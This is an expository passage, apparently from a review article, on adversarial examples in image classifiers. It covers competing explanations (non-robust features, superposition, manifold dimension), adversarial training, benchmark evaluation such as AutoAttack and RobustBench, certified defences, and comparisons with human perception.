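With random new labels, the new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set and 10% for guessing. The visible objects in its training images did not reliably match their labels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, the same procedure gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

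Shifting each label by one place makes the test harder, because the visible content then consistently predicts the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible content would label every test cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, and only 16.2% of its answers matched the shifted labels. Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the procedure with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which should have ignored most faint patterns. The score fell to 5.8%, and 65.5% of the answers matched the shifted labels.

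In a companion experiment they tried to remove the faint patterns. For each training image, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features from both. They then gave the adjusted picture the first image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original images got only 4.5% right under that attack. Since the training method was the same, the images must account for much of the vulnerability.

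This account fits the fact that perturbations made for one network can fool others, because networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Perturbations made for the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned the most from those images.

### Perturbations that carry no such patterns

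Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, found that the perturbations also contain weak traces of patterns that would survive an attack. When the new labels were random, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. They explain the result with shifted labels poorly, because the much stronger visible content favors a different class.

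In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and the network still did well on the original test. He sees the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. If he is right, good accuracy after training on wrong labels is weaker evidence for hidden patterns than it first appears.

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed the attack so that each step pushed one network toward the wrong label and ten others toward the right one. Perturbations limited to 8/255 fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave the intended wrong label for only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

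Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table shows how often the new network's answers on unaltered test images matched the correct labels and how often they matched the shifted ones.

| Perturbations in the training set | Match with correct labels (%) | Match with shifted labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues, from an ordinary network | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, from an adversarially trained network | 5.8 | 65.5 |
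| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran, modified attack | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The new network learned nothing about the correct labels from the modified perturbations, although they fooled the original network almost every time. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's new network relied on the visible content more often than on the hidden patterns. His networks and budget differed from those of Ilyas and colleagues, so how much a network relies on each seems to depend on the set-up.

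Nakkiran also built a task that has no faint patterns to learn. The images are either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. He trained a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the images, the network was robust, so the fragility here came from memorising the wrong labels.

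Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to explain all adversarial examples. They claim that useful faint patterns exist and cause some of the vulnerability, so that part will remain even if researchers remove every quirk. They also pointed out that the perturbations a new network learned nothing from were the same ones that failed to fool other networks, as their account predicts. The evidence supports this narrower claim, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability comes from such patterns.

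### Concepts that share directions

More recent explanations look at how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it may need to represent thousands of concepts, such as "fur" or "wheel". It can do so by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If concept *i* has direction *v*ᵢ and is present with strength *a*ᵢ, then a later layer that reads concept *j* gets

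*a*ⱼ + the sum of *a*ᵢ × (*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ) over all other concepts *i*.

Interference is the sum of what other concepts add to a concept's reading through their overlaps with it. It normally stays small because a photograph contains few concepts. Suppose "corgi" has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 200 other concepts. A photograph that contains five of them at a strength of 1 adds at most 0.5 to the "corgi" reading, and usually less because some overlaps cancel out. An attacker can instead shift all 200 by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the reading. This adds 1.0, as much as a real corgi would. These small shifts inside the network add up in the same way as thousands of small pixel changes.

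Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 and then restore them. These networks store more of the numbers when fewer are above zero at once, so Gorton and Lewis could vary the amount of superposition by changing the data. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where networks stored concepts in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much overlap between concepts as the robust ones.

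The evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because nobody can list all the concepts that a ResNet18 represents. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximately reconstruct a layer's outputs from a small number of directions. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage of the ordinary network from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by nudging many concepts at once. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in a ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

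Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small linear classifiers with a narrow middle layer, for example 6 labels represented in 2 dimensions. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between labels and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine of the angle between the two was 0.97, or 0.92 with 90 labels and 30 dimensions. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, since PGD should find nearly the best perturbation in any linear network. The contents of the best perturbation are more informative. If every label had a separate direction, an attack that turned label 2 into label 6 would change only the inputs for those two labels. Because the directions overlap, the attack also changes inputs for other labels, which makes the perturbation look arbitrary to a person.

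Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the training data affect which concepts overlap, so networks trained on similar data tend to have similar overlaps. In their small networks, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of concepts became more alike. They also report the predicted structure in attacks on larger image classifiers, including ones with a narrow layer added before the last layer.

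They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. Nakkiran's black and white squares support the claim that it isn't necessary, because a network needs only one direction to separate two labels. CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have far more features than their ten labels require, so any superposition that matters in them probably involves concepts other than the labels, or arises because training leaves much of the available space unused.

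### How much a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the images that a network would call a cat, rather than at how one photograph can change its label. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all possible images to which it gives that label with a probability above 0.9. If the set for "cat" reaches almost everywhere in the space of images, every photograph of a dog will be close to an image that the network labels a cat.

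Nobody can list the members of such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sample it. They start with a noise image, whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1. They adjust the pixels along the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", reset any value that leaves the permitted range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this from new noise to get each further sample. The full CIFAR-10 analysis used up to a million samples.

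They measure the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio starts from the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions, and is

(sum of all λ)² ÷ (sum of all λ²).

If samples vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 3² ÷ 3, or 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36 ÷ 18, or 2, because one direction accounts for most of the variance. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first in two dimensions, but only 3.5% further in 20. This method underestimates the number of dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

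Salvatore and colleagues first examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Its sets had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. Real photographs with the same labels had a participation ratio of about 10, and the neighbour method gave about 20. An ImageNet ResNet-50, which they sampled with a lower threshold of 0.8, had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, they conclude that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people do.

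CLIP scores the similarity of any image to any phrase, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with a vague description of their content, and noise scores about 0.25, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6. For phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000, and the samples looked like noise. A string of random letters gave nearly the same result.

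### Distance to an ellipsoid

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the network's set with an ellipsoid that extends in *d* of the *D* dimensions of image space and is flat in the others. They place its centre at random, choose another random point, and ask how far that point is from the ellipsoid. The average squared distance is approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

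where *R* is a kind of average radius.

The 6 comes from the random choice of the two points. A random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between two of them averages 1/6. In each direction where the ellipsoid is flat, nothing reduces this gap, which gives the first term. In the other *d* directions, the ellipsoid extends about *R* towards the point, so only the remaining gap counts. If it extends far enough, the second term is zero.

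CIFAR-10 images have *D* = 3,072 dimensions. If *R* is large enough, the average squared distance from a random point to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is 509, barely less than the 512 between two random points. For a 1,536-dimensional ellipsoid, it is 256. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, it fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid extended in all 3,072 dimensions.

The model shows how high dimension can bring a set closer to everything else, but it does not reproduce the size of real perturbations. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a squared length of about 3, far below 50.

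### Comparing 18 networks

If the high dimension of these sets causes vulnerability, robust networks should have sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. The dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, though none of the networks had been trained to lower it. The squared distance from random noise to the set also rose with robust accuracy, from near zero to about 600. A group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

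The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks. The middle column gives participation ratios, averaged over all ten labels for the first network and limited to the labels with the lowest ratios for the others.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2 | Dog 1,397 | Noise |
| 60.0 | Horse 289, dog 307 | Some recognisable dogs and horses |
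| 71.1 | Deer 80, dog 133, horse 140 | Some recognisable deer, dogs and horses |

Even the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, far above the ratio of about 10 for photographs. Most of their samples also looked like noise.

### What the dimension measures

A correlation across 18 networks does not show that dimension causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could make networks robust in some other way and shrink these sets as a side effect. To test whether it does, someone would have to lower the dimension by a different method and then attack the network.

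A more specific problem is that the sampling starts from uniform noise, and the participation ratio partly reflects that starting point. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, and a million samples would give an estimate of about 3,063. The ordinary network's figure of 3,060 is practically the same. A small change is enough to make that network classify a noise image as a cat, and a million slightly altered noise images are still spread out like noise. This also helps explain the result for random letters, since CLIP can hardly have learned a concept for them.

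In the strict mathematical sense, all of these sets have full dimension, including those of robust networks. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.95, it also gives more than 0.9 to any image close enough to it, in any direction. Networks differ in how evenly the samples spread out.

For the same reason, the two confirmed predictions are not independent. When the search moves a long way from the noise, the samples can lose their initial even spread, so a longer distance and a lower ratio would tend to occur together anyway. To check whether the starting point affects the distances, Salvatore and colleagues began some searches from photographs. The distances were slightly shorter, but their order across networks was the same. This supports the link between distance and robustness, but they do not report the dimension of the samples that started from photographs.

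The threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often assign 95% or more confidence to test photographs they classify correctly, whereas robust ones assign 60 to 70%. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore above a robust network's confidence in a typical photograph of a cat, and the search probably has to go further to reach it.

The study shows that a very small change to almost any random noise image is enough for an ordinary network to accept it confidently, and that robust networks require much larger changes. The case for dimension as the underlying cause is weaker.

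### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts are compatible because they describe different steps. A network could learn faint patterns in the data, store them in superposition, and combine them in near-linear sums, so that small changes to many of them add up. This is also consistent with the need for more data, since Ilyas and colleagues note that a network that has to ignore faint patterns gets less information from each image and so needs more images. Their account conflicts with Nakkiran's only if one of the two is supposed to explain every adversarial example.

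The claim that high dimension makes every classifier vulnerable does conflict with the others. Nakkiran's squares have 3,072 pixel values, yet a simple classifier resists changes almost large enough to turn black into mid-grey. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial training to produce a network that kept 70.9% accuracy against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, while an ordinary network kept none. Vulnerability arises easily in high dimension, but only when something about the data or the training causes it.

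Researchers also disagree about what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a change that makes a network label a cat "deer" adds patterns found in real pictures of deer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may instead add a mixture of unrelated concepts that happen to overlap with "deer" inside the network. They argue that such mixtures could also explain why a new network learns from the relabelled images. Both accounts predict that attacks will transfer between networks with similar training data, so transfer can't show which is right. The effect of adversarial training on superposition can't either, because a network that drops faint patterns has fewer things to store. A better test would vary the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier while keeping its training images the same. If the classifier's vulnerability hardly changed, the patterns in the images would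 be the more likely cause.

Salvatore and colleagues object that faint patterns cannot explain why the whole set of accepted images becomes more compact in robust networks. This objection is not strong, because a network that does not use faint patterns would need large, visible changes before it classified noise as a cat, and such changes towards the same label would make the resulting images more alike. The compactness could therefore be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

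## How far classifiers can be made robust

The most successful defence against small perturbations is adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed images. It works even though researchers have not agreed on why small perturbations fool classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it has raised accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 from zero to about 75%. The best results required many millions of artificial training images. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it often protects only weakly against other kinds of change.

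### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image. In the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, slightly simplified, the aim is

min over θ of ∑ᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ, *y*ᵢ; θ),

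where θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ for a training image and its label. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. With the CIFAR-10 settings that Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, used, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
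3. Keep the perturbations fixed and update the weights as in ordinary training, using the perturbed images and their correct labels.

The next step needs new perturbations, because the old ones may no longer work on the changed network. Some versions also include the original images. Durgule, for example, weighted the losses on original and perturbed images equally.

The linear cat classifier described earlier gave a photograph a cat score of 3, and the worst perturbation lowered this by 4.8. The loss on the unaltered photograph is 0.05, so ordinary training on it barely changes the weights. The loss on the perturbed photograph is 1.97, and its gradient with respect to the cat score is 18 times as large.

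Suppose one input to such a classifier averages μ for cats and −μ for dogs. A positive weight *w* on that input adds *w*μ to a typical cat's score, and the attacker can subtract *w*ε. If μ is smaller than ε, the attack removes more than the weight adds, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero even though the input helps to predict the label. This is the linear counterpart of ignoring the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

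Ten PGD steps make each training step take about 11 times as much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for adversarial training in general. They reduced the computation by training mostly on small images with one attack step, then briefly on full-sized images with three. In one comparison, shrinking the images in the first phase cut computation by three quarters but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

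### Defences that hid the gradient

Many defences that need less computation looked strong at first because they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss. The gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise the value from 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the network's input changes by 16, twice the budget.

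Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Against a step such as rounding, the attacker applies the real step when computing the network's answer, but treats it as if it left the image unchanged when calculating the gradient. Against a defence that changes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls the result an "evaluation crisis" because so many published figures had been too high.

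A few checks can expose a hidden gradient. PGD should succeed more often than attacks that don't use the gradient, and more often with many steps than with one. Accuracy should also fall to chance or below once the allowed change to each pixel is large enough to turn every image grey. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably at fault.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack to make such mistakes less likely. An image counts as robust only if none of four attacks, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), makes the model misclassify it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on differences between scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack,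 tries random changes and needs no gradient. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) gives an example of a network tested on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 46 correctly without an attack and 29 after an ordinary PGD attack. AutoAttack's first component leaves 27 correct and its second leaves 26, so robust accuracy on these images is at most 52%.

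RobustBench ranks models by this test, but it generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and produce their answers without running an optimisation of their own. Croce and colleagues explain that defences outside these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. The ranking also takes account of stronger attacks from other researchers. One model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with perturbations computed on the network it was built from. A defence from a 2020 conference paper is near the bottom of the list, with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy.

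### Problems with the current tests

PGD and most related attacks raise the loss, which doesn't always change the network's answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of two perturbed versions of one image. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30% and the runner-up 20%. In the second, the correct label has 35% but a wrong one has 57%. The first has the higher loss, 1.20 against 1.06, yet only the second fools the network. In their tests on CIFAR-10, PGD missed 1.5 to 3% of images in this way. Their own attack, which also raises the probability of the strongest wrong label, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on 58.8% of images, compared with 56.6% for PGD. It does about as well as AutoAttack, and combining the two works better than using either alone.

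In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to testing at a single perturbation budget, ε. One model may beat another at 8/255 but lose to it at 12/255, so a ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of ε. When they varied the budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. They propose measuring accuracy over the whole range of budgets, using a set of attacks that testers can extend. Their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under ℓ2 and on up to 10 of 13 under ℓ∞. The figures for ℓ∞, the norm used in most published results, therefore seem close to what current attacks can achieve, but nobody knows how far they are from the true worst case.

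AutoAttack is also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on a high-end processor to test one large ImageNet model on 1,000 images. Their alternative calculates one gradient for each of a few pictures and measures how well the outlines in the gradient match those in the picture, without running any attack. It put about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as the attacks did, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest using it for a first screening, and it may be accurate enough for that.

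### The best results so far

A large convolutional network from Bartoldson and others (2024) led the CIFAR-10 ranking that RobustBench published in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. A variant of that network had a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack designed for its extra component cut the figure to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a transformer that is not on the list.

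| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and others | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
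| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader in May 2026 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The ImageNet leaderboard is also behind the best published result. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 by training a network with a billion weights on about a billion captioned web images. The best networks still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than a quarter of ImageNet images, under perturbations that leave most pictures easy to recognise.

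### Guarantees

A stronger attack can always lower these figures. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The user adds random bell-curve noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if the network gives this label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

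*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the errors. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat". An attacker would benefit most if the other 1% all lay beyond a flat boundary. That boundary would be 2.326 standard deviations of the noise from the image, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image that far would put it on the boundary, where half of the noisy copies would still be labelled "cat". With any smaller move, or any other arrangement of the errors, "cat" keeps its majority.

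An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers a change of 5.3/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.76/255 in an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed to change each value by up to 8/255, which can give an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. To cover all such changes, the network would have to label 99.97% of the noisy copies as cats. Raising σ increases the radius for a given *p*, but more noise makes the picture harder to recognise, and σ = 0.5 is already half the range from black to white.

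In practice the user also has to estimate *p* from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", the user can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. A larger radius requires more copies, and so more time per image. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the smoothed classifier's label, which may still be wrong.

Other methods give guarantees for the ℓ∞ norm directly. One such CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at a budget of 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two close figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about half that of the leading networks without guarantees.

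### More data and larger networks

Most of the progress in robustness on CIFAR-10 since 2020 has come with larger networks and more training images, made with image generators. Bartoldson and others used 300 million artificial images, compared with the 50,000 in the original training set. They also fitted formulas for how robust accuracy depends on network size, the number of images and the quality of the artificial ones. They found that earlier record holders had used more computation than necessary for their level of robustness. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%.

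To understand that limit, they showed people some of the perturbed images that had fooled their best network. They estimated from this small test that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer showed what the original label said. Such images fail the third condition in the definition of an adversarial example, so 100% at 8/255 is not a sensible goal. By this estimate, people are still about 16 points ahead of the network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues from tests of robust ImageNet networks that closing that gap would not ensure that a network sorts images as people do.

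More data helps much less without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often visible changes, such as geometric masks, noise and artistic styles, turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. At that pace, lowering it to 10% would take hundreds of trillions of images.

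A tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate by 13.4 points. These two estimates overlap because the larger models had usually trained on more images. DINOv2-G had the lowest rate, 10.3%, although some other models had trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute its low rate partly to the careful selection of its training images.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

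*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and others, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. With illustrative numbers, one strong input is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but has the wrong sign 5% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak inputs averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1.

A classifier that adds up the weak inputs is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 makes every cat's weak inputs look exactly like a dog's, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. No classifier can match the first one's accuracy and the second one's robustness. When the strong input indicates "cat" and the weak ones indicate "dog", an accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones,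 and the attacker can create that situation at will. If the strong input is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate without the attack is therefore at most 19% accurate under it.

Real networks lose accuracy when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* compares 90 robust models with ordinary networks of the same design. On average, the robust models had 7.9 points less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points less on ImageNet at 4/255. The true loss may be larger, because many of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra images that the ordinary ones lacked. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, but the ordinary network was trained with an older recipe.

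The proof applies to real photographs only if they lack enough strong evidence for the right label. People can still recognise perturbed images, which suggests that most photographs have enough. Yang, Rashtchian and others (2020) found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels always differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual limit on perturbations. So there is a function that labels all of these images correctly, even after any allowed perturbation, although training may not find it.

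Experiments also show that the clean accuracy lost in making a classifier robust depends on the training set. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, and it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under PGD. When 90% of the training images were artificial, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Transformers need a lot of data, so convolutional networks may gain less from artificial images. Lowering β, the weight on robustness in the loss function, from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.1% to 95.2% and robust accuracy slightly, from 70.7% to 71.2%.

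Accuracy and robustness can still conflict at larger perturbation budgets. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), training with a budget of 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of ImageNet networks by 20 to 25 points. Giving each image its own budget recovered more than 10 of those points, but robust accuracy at 16/255 fell by 13 points. The evidence supports a loss of accuracy for particular networks, datasets and budgets, and that loss has been shrinking. It does not support the claim that accuracy and robustness must always conflict.

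### Protection against one kind of change

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too small to turn a black pixel white, so a network trained with that budget never trains on such changes. The digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues lost all its accuracy when attackers could change the background freely. Protection also weakens when changes exceed the training budget. Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 58.8% of images at 8/255, the budget used in training, and on 92.6% at 16/255. RobustBench has no ranking for changes confined to a few pixels, so a defence can score well on RobustBench and still be weak against such changes.

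Adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling ordinary changes to an image, such as fog. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad variations in brightness, which fog disturbs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training usually improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. But on ImageNet, one adversarially trained network averaged 36.1% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50, though the two networks differ in design.

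Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on pictures partly covered by coloured geometric masks. After this training, the networks could handle masks with new shapes but not new colours.

Some protection carries over to attacks a network wasn't trained on, and larger networks seem to gain more of it. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their billion-weight network only on ℓ∞ perturbations. It still beat the best earlier networks trained that way by about 14 points on ℓ2 attacks and 13 on ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

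### Are robust networks easier to reuse?

Salman, Ilyas and others (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust networks often transfer to new tasks better than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. The correlation that Kornblith and colleagues found would suggest the opposite. On their 12 datasets, robust networks usually beat ordinary ones with linear probes and matched or beat them after fine-tuning. The best perturbation size to use in training varied from one dataset to another. Robust networks may transfer better because they have to rely on larger structures that many tasks share, while ordinary networks also learn faint patterns that are specific to ImageNet's labels.

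That study measured accuracy on unaltered images. The results on whether robustness itself survives a change of task are less encouraging. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested versions of CLIP that were adversarially trained on a small set of ImageNet pictures. On photographs of flowers, the most robust version had an accuracy of 4.95% under an attack of 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 28.9%, compared with 65.4% for the original CLIP. Training on a wider range of pictures seems to help. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), adversarial training on web images and their captions gave CLIP an average robust accuracy of 35.6% on its test datasets, and extra terms in the loss raised this to 38.4%. The attack budget there was only 1/255, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

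Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect more from broad training. They analysed a simple transformer, with one layer and no non-linear steps, that receives a few labelled examples along with the item to classify. After adversarial training on many different tasks, it can classify items from a new task robustly, even though the examples it receives are unaltered and its weights stay fixed. It does this by relying more on whichever inputs are robust in the new task. However, it needs more examples than an ordinarily trained transformer and is less accurate on unaltered items. The proof covers simplified data, so it does not establish that a large vision model would behave the same way.

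## Whether people are fooled by the same images

People easily recognise most of the perturbed images that defeat even the best adversarially trained networks, but people and networks are rarely tested under comparable conditions. A network receives exact pixel values and has to choose from a fixed list of labels. A person looks at a screen, usually for as long as they like, and can describe the picture in any words. The difference in performance therefore doesn't show on its own that people have something classifiers lack. When researchers made the test conditions more alike, perturbations computed to fool networks also influenced people, but only slightly.

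### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does in a particular test (performance). Infants drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. They look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, which suggests that they do know. The distinction can also help confirm that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught one chimpanzee sign language, but it still never learned the grammar.

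Viewing conditions can create a misleading difference between people and classifiers. Some perturbations are too small to change any value that an ordinary screen displays, and human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. If people can't see a perturbation, their resistance to it reveals little about how they recognise objects. The permitted answers can also create a misleading difference, because a network shown static has to choose one of its labels, while a person can say "static". Burgert and colleagues raised a similar concern about the silhouette icons in the texture experiment.

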